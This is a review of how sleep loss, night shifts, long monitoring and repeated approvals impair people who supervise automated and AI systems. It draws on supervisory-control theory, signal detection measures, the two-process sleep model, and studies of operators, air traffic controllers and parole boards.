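# How fatigue, emotion, inexperience and character limit the judgment of people who operate automated systems

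## What operators of automated systems judge, and what limits them

An operator is a person who supervises an automated or AI system and can intervene in it. Airline pilots, power station controllers and programmers who approve the actions of AI software are all operators. The machine performs most of the task, but the operator has to notice when it goes wrong and decide what to do. People judge less well when they are short of sleep, angry or new to the job, and sometimes because of their character. These limits matter to lawmakers as well as employers, since Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, on the assumption that they will catch what technical safeguards miss.

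### Supervisory control

Engineers call this work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. They took the term from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back summaries of the results. In their account, the operator repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the outcome. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function, with good reason, since a person may see that a reading is odd without knowing why.

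AI systems have made approval a more prominent task. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished approving a system's output ("human in the loop") from watching the system and being able to step in ("human on the loop"). An operator may therefore have to monitor, diagnose, approve and take over, often within one shift.

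In Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a nuclear control room, electronics trigger the main safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection, when conditions become extremely abnormal. The operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. Suppose one gauge shows coolant flow falling while nearby gauges look normal. The crew must work out whether the pump or the gauge has failed, and if they are wrong, they may shut down a healthy system or leave a faulty one running.

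Suppose a programmer gives a maintenance job to an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through many steps without detailed instructions. The agent edits files and runs tests on its own, but the software stops before any command that would delete data and shows it to the programmer for approval. Most of the requests are harmless, but one would delete the wrong database, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the others. The programmer may reach it after forty routine approvals, when approval fatigue, the tendency to check requests less carefully as they accumulate, may have set in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts such agents among the systems that require new forms of oversight, though anyone who has worked in a control room would recognise the programmer's position.

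### Why automation leaves people the hard cases

The classic account of that position is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. They can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, for which the designers may have provided little support.

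Taking over is the hardest of these. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, so they must take unusual actions and should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to leave them less skilled and busier, partly because unused skills decay and partly because a person who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a process by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

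Bainbridge thought that an operator monitoring a computer could not check in real time whether it was following its rules if it weighed more variables than a person can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate for the task, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for a drifting variable until the drift is too large to correct. Making operators keep a log to hold their attention does not help much because, she observed, they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

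Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on scattered studies and some anecdote (at one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual). It has held up well. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, considered the problems she described still unresolved. The tribute also cited an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. Automation can still improve overall performance, even when it makes the operator's job harder. Bainbridge cited work by Ephrath and Young, who found that manual control gave better results for a single control loop, but the autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator.

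### Three kinds of limit

Bainbridge's argument is about the job, so it would apply even to an alert, experienced and careful operator. Operators also differ from one another, and each one varies over time. Their limits can be sorted by how long they last.

A state is a condition, such as sleepiness or anger, that passes in minutes or days. Inexperience lasts months or years and lessens with practice. A trait is a lasting tendency, such as conscientiousness or impulsivity, that changes little. A simple rule based on these durations would be to wait for a state to pass, train inexperienced people, and transfer decisions from people of bad character to another person or a machine, for a shift or permanently.

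The rule is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt each part of it. An operator cannot stop to sleep while a reactor is failing. Training can rehearse only faults that somebody has foreseen. Bainbridge pointed out that no one can be taught properties of a system that nobody knows, although people can practise solving problems with the information they have. An operator whose character seems to be at fault may be an ordinary operator in a bad system. According to Strauch, the finding that operator error caused the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led managers, designers and regulators to call for eliminating operators. The researchers Jens Rasmussen and Charles Perrow answered that such accidents came from the systems in which operators worked. Giving the decision to a machine also means that someone has to supervise the machine, which brings back Bainbridge's problem.

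### Four conditions for effective oversight

To test the rule, we need an account of what a limit takes away from an operator. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) provide a useful one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
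- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Severe sleep loss can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

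All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Three of them, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, are also the conditions under which Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for an outcome. An operator too exhausted to direct her own actions is therefore not responsible, in that respect, for the fault she misses, although an employer who knew of the risk and could have prevented it may be.

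Three of the conditions correspond roughly to the three kinds of limit. States such as exhaustion threaten self-control, inexperience restricts epistemic access, and bad character shows in unfitting intentions. Causal power depends mostly on equipment and authority, so even a well-rested operator lacks it if the stop button is broken.

This pairing is an interpretation made here to test the rule. Sterz and colleagues do not propose it, and their analysis is less tidy. They classify exhaustion as a state and conscientiousness as a trait, but link both to the same three conditions. Exhaustion tends to weaken epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and conscientiousness tends to strengthen them. In their view, training can help with all four of their conditions. So an operator who did not know what was happening may have been new, tired or careless, and the missing knowledge alone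 does not show which.

Two common failures fit the scheme even less well. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (omission) and acting on wrong advice (commission). The programmer who approves a deletion because the agent described it as safe shows this bias. Complacency is checking a usually reliable machine less often than its real failure rate warrants, as when a plant controller stops looking at a gauge because it has always been right.

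Neither failure can be attributed entirely to the operator's state, inexperience or character. Research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found complacency in both experts and novices, and more of it with highly reliable systems. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Fatigue may still contribute. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. Sterz and colleagues even consider it rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a machine performs well. If these accounts are right, much of the problem comes from the machine's record and the workload, and even a rested, trained and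 conscientious operator would be susceptible.

### Measuring judgment

Counting missed faults is a poor way to measure an operator's judgment, because people miss faults for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates two of them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the reasoning in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each time the operator checks the system, she forms an impression of how wrong things look. These impressions scatter around a low value during normal running and a higher one during a fault, but the two ranges overlap. She calls a fault whenever her impression passes some threshold, so she can miss one because the fault looks too much like normal running or because her threshold is too high.

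Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and expresses how well she tells a fault from normal running. The response criterion, c, expresses how much evidence she demands. It is the distance of her threshold from the neutral point, where the two curves cross. A positive c means that she is reluctant to call a fault, and a negative c that she is quick to. If H is the share of faults she catches and F the share of normal readings on which she raises a false alarm, then

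d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ (Z(H) + Z(F))

where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An operator who catches 84% of faults with 16% false alarms has Z values of about +1 and −1, so her d' is 2 and her c is 0. From there her performance can worsen in two ways.

| Operator | d' | c | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
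| More reluctant to raise an alarm | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Worse at telling faults from normal running | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

Either change leaves her missing 31% of faults, or about three of the 10 faults in a set of 1,000 readings. In the same set, she would raise about 66 false alarms if she were reluctant to raise an alarm, and about 305 if she discriminated poorly. An accident provides a single miss and no false-alarm rate, so an inquiry can seldom distinguish the two cases from the accident alone.

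Instructions can change a person's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they decide. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. An operator who can no longer tell a fault from normal running needs a different remedy, perhaps sleep, practice or a better display.

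A shift in the criterion need not be a mistake, either. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected value of the payoffs, which differ from job to job. When one reading in 100 is a fault, a neutral criterion is best only if missing a fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less serious than that, some reluctance to report a fault is correct.

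Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d' is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, and that simple yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they do. The method also requires someone to know which cases really were faults. This is easy enough with a broken pump, but can be disputed for AI systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend the theory to detecting unfair outputs and point out that one must first choose a standard of fairness.

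Even so, the two measures can show changes that accuracy misses. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, either alone or with AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation from the AI required less evidence to answer yes than people who worked alone. Those who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation showed no significant shift. Knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion, so Benk and Miller concluded that expertise does not protect against the shift. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about the task, and each person completed only 20 trials, so it is unclear whether a trained controller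 would shift in the same way.

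## How sleep loss and night work impair judgment

Sleepiness is the easiest state to study because researchers can produce it by keeping people awake and can roughly predict its severity. It also seems to be the state most worth waiting out, since sleep cures it, though people who have been short of sleep for weeks often fail to notice how impaired they are. In at least one experiment, tired operators even supervised a machine more carefully than rested ones.

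### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most predictions of sleepiness start from the two-process model, which the Zurich sleep researcher Alexander Borbély first presented in 1979. *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces the model to an experiment on rats. He and a colleague kept the animals awake for 24 hours and let them sleep when their active period began. The slow brain waves that mark deep sleep increased at once, and then again about 12 hours later. Borbély inferred that sleep is governed by both a need that grows with time awake and a daily rhythm that runs regardless of time awake. Animals whose body clock his group had destroyed still slept more deeply after sleep loss, which suggests that the two processes are separate.

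The need for sleep, or sleep pressure, can be written as a number H between 0 and 1. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, give equations that amount to

awake: H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: H(t) = H₀ e^(−t/4.2)

where H₀ is the pressure when the person wakes up or falls asleep, and t is the number of hours since then. Pressure climbs towards 1 during the day, quickly at first and then more slowly. It falls much faster during sleep, losing 63% of its value in 4.2 hours. By these equations, someone who sleeps eight hours every night wakes with a pressure of about 0.09 and goes to bed at about 0.62.

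The body clock adds to this pressure or offsets it, depending on the time of day. Skeldon and Dijk represent it as a wave that shifts the thresholds at which a person falls asleep and wakes up. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* uses a simpler formula, B = H − 0.13x, in which B is sleepiness and x is the clock's push towards wakefulness. Suppose that x is a smooth wave that peaks at +1 at 6 p.m. and bottoms out at −1 at 6 a.m., roughly where Skeldon and Dijk place the low point in young adults. An operator who gets up at 8 a.m. after a normal night, and then works through the following night, would go through these values:

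| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Effect of the clock | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 4 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 6 p.m. | 10 | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| Midnight | 16 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 6 a.m. | 22 | 0.73 | +0.13 | 0.86 |
| Noon | 28 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

An operator who stays awake all night is sleepier at 6 a.m. than at noon, even though by noon she has been awake six hours longer. A limit on duty hours alone does not account for this, because it applies equally to shifts that end at dawn and shifts that end at dinner time.

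People can stay awake when the model predicts sleep. Skeldon and Dijk describe this as "wake effort", an extra push that raises the threshold for falling asleep. In their account, the person has to keep pushing until the body clock again keeps them awake later in the day. An operator on a night shift may therefore be working to stay awake while also running the plant.

The model also omits sleep inertia, the grogginess and slowness that people often experience just after waking, when sleep pressure in the model is at its lowest. Sleep inertia wears off as the person stays awake, but an operator woken from a nap by an alarm may have to make her most important decision before it does.

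### Two weeks of short nights

Researchers usually measure the effects of sleepiness with the psychomotor vigilance task. *Electrodermal Activity Is Sensitive to Sleep Deprivation* describes a 10-minute version in which a person watches a screen and presses a button as fast as possible whenever a stimulus appears, at random intervals of two to 10 seconds. A response that takes more than half a second counts as a lapse. In *A Pilot Study Exploring the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Analogue Measures*, O'Hagan, Issartel and colleagues (2018) found more lapses in seven students after 24 hours awake. They found no significant loss of working memory, but with only seven people they could easily have missed a real one.

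The task is sensitive to sleep loss, but it measures only whether an operator is paying attention at all. Because every stimulus calls for the same response, the task does not test whether she can tell a fault from normal operation.

Hans Van Dongen, then at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment on chronic short sleep, which Science News reported in 2003 in *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost*. They had 48 healthy adults spend eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, or go without sleep for three nights. People in the six-hour and four-hour groups got steadily worse on every cognitive task, until they did as badly as people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep.

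Lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. If people sleep for all the time they are in bed, six-hour nights add roughly 2.2 hours of this extra time awake a day, or 30 over two weeks, and four-hour nights add 58 over two weeks. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) took this as evidence that the extra time awake, rather than the lost sleep, causes the damage, and defended that view against a critic, Charles Czeisler. The two explanations are hard to separate because anyone who sleeps less, including someone on a bad roster, is awake for longer.

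The two-process model does not predict this steady decline. With the constants given above, someone who drops from eight hours of sleep to four wakes with a pressure of 0.27 after the first short night and 0.29 after the second, and the pressure barely changes after that. Sleep itself does follow this pattern: in Van Dongen's experiment, the slow waves of deep sleep changed at once and then hardly at all, and *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* found little evidence that sleep drive builds up across nights. Performance must depend on something that recovers more slowly. Skeldon and Dijk note that some versions of the model use time constants of about 45 hours, which may predict performance better. An employer who tested a roster with the shorter constants would conclude that two weeks of four-hour nights were hardly worse than three such nights.

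Sleep-deprived people also seem to judge their own condition badly. Van Dongen's participants felt sleepier after the first short nights, but then their sleepiness ratings rose only slightly while their performance kept falling. The ratings did not clearly differ between the six-hour and four-hour groups. In a six-week laboratory study of 11 adults, participants' reactions slowed from week to week while they thought they were improving.

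This gap may be specific to long stretches of short sleep. *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* found that young adults who had lost a moderate amount of sleep knew they were doing worse, even though they were trying harder. The paper suggests that this awareness may fade over repeated nights of short sleep. *Self-Reported Sleepiness after 2, 4, and 7 Consecutive Night Shifts*, a study of 73 Danish police officers, is consistent with that. The officers' estimated sleep loss grew from about three hours after two night shifts to more than eight after seven, but they reported no more sleepiness. However, they took no performance test, so they may have coped well.

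If the gap is real, asking operators whether they are fit to work is a weak safeguard, particularly late in a run of night shifts. The same roster will also affect some people more than others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, and that this vulnerability resembles a lasting trait.

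A quick reaction test can also fail to show that someone's judgment is still impaired. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still made too many errors of inhibition, responding when they should have held back. They needed another night, with eight hours in bed, before everything returned to normal. A programmer in that condition might read an AI agent's request promptly but approve it too soon.

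### Failing to notice that the rules have changed

Besides staying awake and attentive, an operator has to revise her opinion when the evidence changes. In *Feedback Blunting*, Whitney and colleagues (2015) tested this by keeping 13 adults awake for 62 hours while another 13 slept normally. Participants had to learn from feedback which stimuli to respond to and which to ignore. The researchers then reversed the rule without warning, making every previously correct response wrong.

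The sleep-deprived group had some trouble learning the original rule and far more trouble with the reversal. They had more attention lapses than the rested group, but the lapses did not account for the failure to adapt. Working memory did not explain it either, since their test performance had not significantly worsened. However, their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, responded less when they were told they were right or wrong. Whitney and colleagues concluded that a tired person may notice an error without it having much effect on the next decision.

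In a control room, failing to revise a diagnosis could matter more than reacting slowly. Suppose a controller decides early in the night that a low coolant reading comes from a bad gauge, and then the readings on two neighbouring gauges also begin to fall. She may see all three readings and still act on her original diagnosis.

Still, 62 hours awake is far longer than a night shift requires, and pressing a button in response to symbols is much simpler than diagnosing a fault in a plant. Milder sleep loss seems to have a more selective effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* found that people on short sleep remained responsive to rewards but made less effort to combine feedback over time. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, people became worse at using negative feedback as early as eight hours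 into the deprivation. If fatigue weakens the effect of bad news before that of good news, a tired operator will learn too little from a near miss but still take encouragement from each routine success.

### A night shift with an unreliable aid

Researchers in Berlin tested 32 engineering students and found that tired participants relied less on the machine. The findings above suggest the opposite, since checking the machine takes effort and a sleepy person has little to spare.

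The students supervised a simulated life-support system that automatically kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits until something broke. An alarm then sounded, and the student had to identify the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. As secondary tasks, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirm the connection with the cabin by clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

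For half of the students, an automated aid only named the cause of a fault, and for the rest it also carried out the whole response once they confirmed it. All the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which then stayed visible for 10 seconds. The researchers warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

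Every student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. They got up at 8 a.m. before each session, so they began the night session after 20 hours awake, on much the same schedule as the operator in the table above. Half of them had the day session first. In each session they worked by hand for 40 minutes, with the aid for two hours, and by hand again for 40 minutes. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of its last block in the second session, when it gave its first wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students experienced this failure during the day and 16 at night.

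| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average reaction time in the vigilance task | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time spent before ordering a repair | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The difference in checking was closely connected with who made the mistake, even though it looks small. During the day, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had looked at all of them. The seven had also checked less and less over the session, a sign of growing complacency.

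The night group seems more likely to have caught the error by gathering more evidence than by being suspicious of everything because they were tired. With the aid's help, students ordered the correct repair at the first attempt for more than 98% of faults, and they did no worse at night than by day, so they can seldom have rejected a correct diagnosis. In signal detection theory, this looks more like better sensitivity than a change in the response criterion, but one wrong diagnosis per student is too few to calculate either measure.

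The extra care at night took more effort by the students' own ratings, and they confirmed the connection with the cabin more and more slowly as the night session went on, though they kept up the carbon dioxide records equally well. Students whose aid carried out the whole response dealt with faults as fast at night as by day while they had it. Once they had to work by hand again, they were considerably slower at night than by day. Students whose aid only named the cause did not show this additional slowdown. The statistical evidence for this contrast is borderline (p = 0.05), but the contrast is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, because the aid that did most to make up for tiredness also left its users least ready to work without it.

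### Effort and its price

The Berlin researchers explained their results with psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model. According to Hockey, people under stress or fatigue protect the goals they consider most important by trying harder and by putting less effort into the rest. Their performance on the main task may therefore look normal. The strain shows in secondary tasks, in a switch to simpler ways of working and in how tiring they find the job.

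In earlier experiments on supervisory control, operators who had gone a night without sleep still diagnosed faults well, but they gathered less information while monitoring and did worse on secondary tasks. The Berlin researchers therefore thought that tired students might save effort by trusting the aid. They also thought the students might check more, to guard against their own mistakes, and this is what happened.

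The model fits both results, which is a weakness. According to the model, operators protect the goals they consider important, but identifying those goals requires other information. The Berlin students were explicitly told to check the aid, so checking was part of their main task. An operator whose manager measures her by the number of requests she clears might protect her speed and let the checking go, and the model would fit that result equally well after the event.

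The Berlin finding rests on few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between seven errors and one. If one more student had made the mistake at night, the p-value would have risen to about 0.11, and most researchers would have called the difference inconclusive. The participants were students aged 19 to 32, the researchers had excluded extreme evening types, and each student saw the aid fail only once.

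The set-up also favoured the tired students. An alarm announced each fault, so they never had to notice one during an uneventful stretch, when lapses of attention do the most harm. They had enough time to check and could open every reading they needed with a click. The researchers thought that the additional checking might occur only when the workload is fairly low, because a sleepy person then has a reason to keep busy. These conditions don't invalidate the result, but they limit it to operators who know that something has happened and have the means to investigate.

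Related experiments support the broader idea of compensation, though they did not test an aid that fails. *Simulated Spaceflight Operations Under Sleep Deprivation and Confinement* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) summarises studies that used an earlier simulator of cabin air management. In all of them, crews under various kinds of stress kept up their main task, though they sometimes did worse on secondary ones. For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues confined eight students for 72 hours without sleep and had them work through emergency procedures for a spacecraft. These students took longer than 12 rested ones. The time they needed for manual operations rose by about 30% between the ninth hour and the 33rd, and the researchers concluded that sleep loss affected manual skill more readily than perception and judgment. However, the students followed on-screen flowcharts through each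 procedure, so they needed little of the kind of judgment that an unexpected fault requires.

### Air traffic controllers on shift

Experienced operators with real responsibilities might compensate for fatigue better than students, or they might be more worn down to begin with. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from the workplace. Seventeen licensed controllers took a three-minute vigilance test before their shifts, during breaks and afterwards. They had to press a button each time a stimulus appeared, which happened every three seconds. The tests yielded 471 usable results.

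The controllers reacted more slowly and had more lapses after a shift than before it. They seldom missed a stimulus altogether, and misses did not become significantly more common as the shift went on. Drogoul and colleagues interpret this to mean that the controllers deliberately traded speed for accuracy, much as Hockey's model would suggest. The test cannot confirm that interpretation because the paper does not report false alarms, which are needed to tell careful responding from slow responding.

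Controllers felt much sleepier on evening and night shifts, but their average reaction times were not significantly slower than on day shifts. Only their fastest reactions showed a significantly different pattern, slowing towards the end of the later shifts. With 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Its most worrying finding is that even before starting work, controllers reacted more slowly than a comparison group of 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. Drogoul and colleagues suspect lasting fatigue from accumulated sleep loss and incomplete recovery between shifts, which would fit Van Dongen's results. But the controllers were 42 years old on average and the comparison group 23, and reactions slow with age. The researchers also did not measure how much the controllers had slept. A comparison with rested controllers of the same age would show how much of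 the difference is due to fatigue.

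## How long monitoring and repeated approvals wear down attention

Even a well-rested person can lose attention within an hour when watching for something that rarely happens, because the task itself wears attention down. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The longer people monitor, the fewer signals they detect or the more slowly they respond. People who approve an AI agent's requests may lose attention in a similar way, even though they have plenty to do, but researchers have only begun to measure this.

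### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour of a two-hour watch, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People caught about 85% of these jumps in the first half-hour, about 75% in the second, and slightly fewer after that.

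Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention. Their theory predicts that performance will fall furthest on difficult tasks, and a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found this pattern. Others think that the watcher still has enough attention, but their mind wanders because the task does not hold it. A related explanation is underload, in which people with too little to do become bored and disengage. The remedy depends on the cause, since a depleted watcher needs rest or an easier task, but a bored one may need more to do.

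It is also unclear whether watchers lose sensitivity or merely become more reluctant to respond. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) questioned the evidence for lost sensitivity, and Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed their critique. The question is hard to settle because greater reluctance alone can lower calculated sensitivity. Suppose a watcher has a true sensitivity (d') of 4, catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on about one normal reading in 740. In a block of 100 normal readings, she will probably raise none. If she becomes more reluctant to respond, so that her criterion rises by half a standard deviation, she catches 69% of signals and probably still raises no false alarms. Because d' cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers often enter half a false alarm instead, which here is 0.5%. Her calculated d' then falls from about 3.6 to 3.1, although her true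 d' is still 4.

### Supervising several aircraft

Operators at work seldom have to stare at a clock, as some laboratory volunteers do, and they tend to get breaks from monitoring that the volunteers don't get. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the decline in vigilance over time comes largely from laboratory displays that bore people and leave them with no sense of control. Casner and Schooler (2015) observed airline pilots and found that their monitoring did not deteriorate over long periods, although they missed things when other tasks interrupted them or when they daydreamed.

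Warm and his colleagues had argued instead in 1996 that automation, however good the display, increasingly turns active jobs into monitoring jobs and so makes a decrement more likely. Simulations of drone work support both sides. In one, people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour. In a follow-up, the decline disappeared when participants could destroy a threat they detected with a click of the mouse.

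Researchers in Florida then tested a longer, more varied job, in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours after about an hour of training. The drones flew themselves and sent back images for the students to check. In one task, an automated aid suggested how many green diamonds an image contained. In the other, it marked the tanks it had classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to accept or overrule it. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape. The aid was right 60% of the time for about half the students and 87% of the time for the rest. Seven to nine images of each kind arrived every 15 minutes, along with smaller jobs such as answering messages.

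By the end, the students felt far less engaged, though they had rated the workload at only about 36 out of 100. Their accuracy in counting diamonds held up fairly well in the second hour, but their accuracy with the tanks fell. The table shows how much accuracy on the tank task changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one.

| Minutes | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 87% of the time |
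|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| 30–45 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 |
| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 |
| 105–120 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

Students using the less reliable aid stayed accurate for 45 minutes, became less accurate over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the map showed the drones nearing the end of their routes. In laboratory tests, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, so it seems that having a varied job delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

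The theory that attention runs out does not easily explain the late recovery, because the students had not rested. The researchers suggested that the students' attention had slowly declined but that extra motivation made up for it near the end. Underload explains the low workload and loss of engagement more directly, but it does not explain why performance fell most on the harder task. The figures are also noisy. The group with the better aid did much worse in the second 15 minutes and then recovered immediately, which fatigue can hardly explain. Some blocks may have contained harder images, and the aid's accuracy varied slightly from block to block.

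The students accepted the aid's advice about tanks less and less often, especially from the less reliable version, although the researchers had expected tired students to save effort by trusting it more. They relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. The researchers' explanation is that assessing the advice had become an extra task, which tired students dropped. Tired students in the Berlin experiment did not trust their aid blindly either, but they checked it more carefully, while the students in Florida seem to have ignored theirs. However, both versions of the Florida aid were wrong often enough for people to notice, whereas most commands a coding agent submits for approval are harmless.

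### Does deciding wear people out?

The Florida students made about one decision a minute on the two image tasks. According to a popular theory, a long run of decisions is tiring in itself. Maier, Powell and colleagues' *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up.

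The best-known evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole boards, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It examined rulings by experienced judges whose two daily food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, so tired judges appeared to be taking the easy option.

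That conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, obtained data on 227 decisions from 12 further hearing days and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff. The order was not random. Boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last.

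Glöckner (2023) used a simulation to show that much of the pattern could arise even if judges weren't tired. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so if a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones that end in refusal.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, report that an unpublished replication of the parole study found a weaker effect. They also see a wider problem in this research, because almost any trend over a working day can be interpreted as decision fatigue. For example, researchers have counted both more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery as signs of it.

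Andersson and colleagues fixed their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical helpline. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to be seen, on a five-level scale. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate callers' needs as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often fall back on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

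The strongest test used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked about 36 minutes and handled four. Both groups drew calls from the same pool in essentially random order. Across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses' ratings were higher by 0.07 of a level, or 0.05 standard deviations. The 95% interval ran from about zero to 0.10, and the researchers had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.20. The odds that a nurse chose her usual rating were 7% higher on the morning shift, which is also compatible with no difference. Comparisons of calls just before and just after breaks showed small differences in the opposite direction to the prediction.

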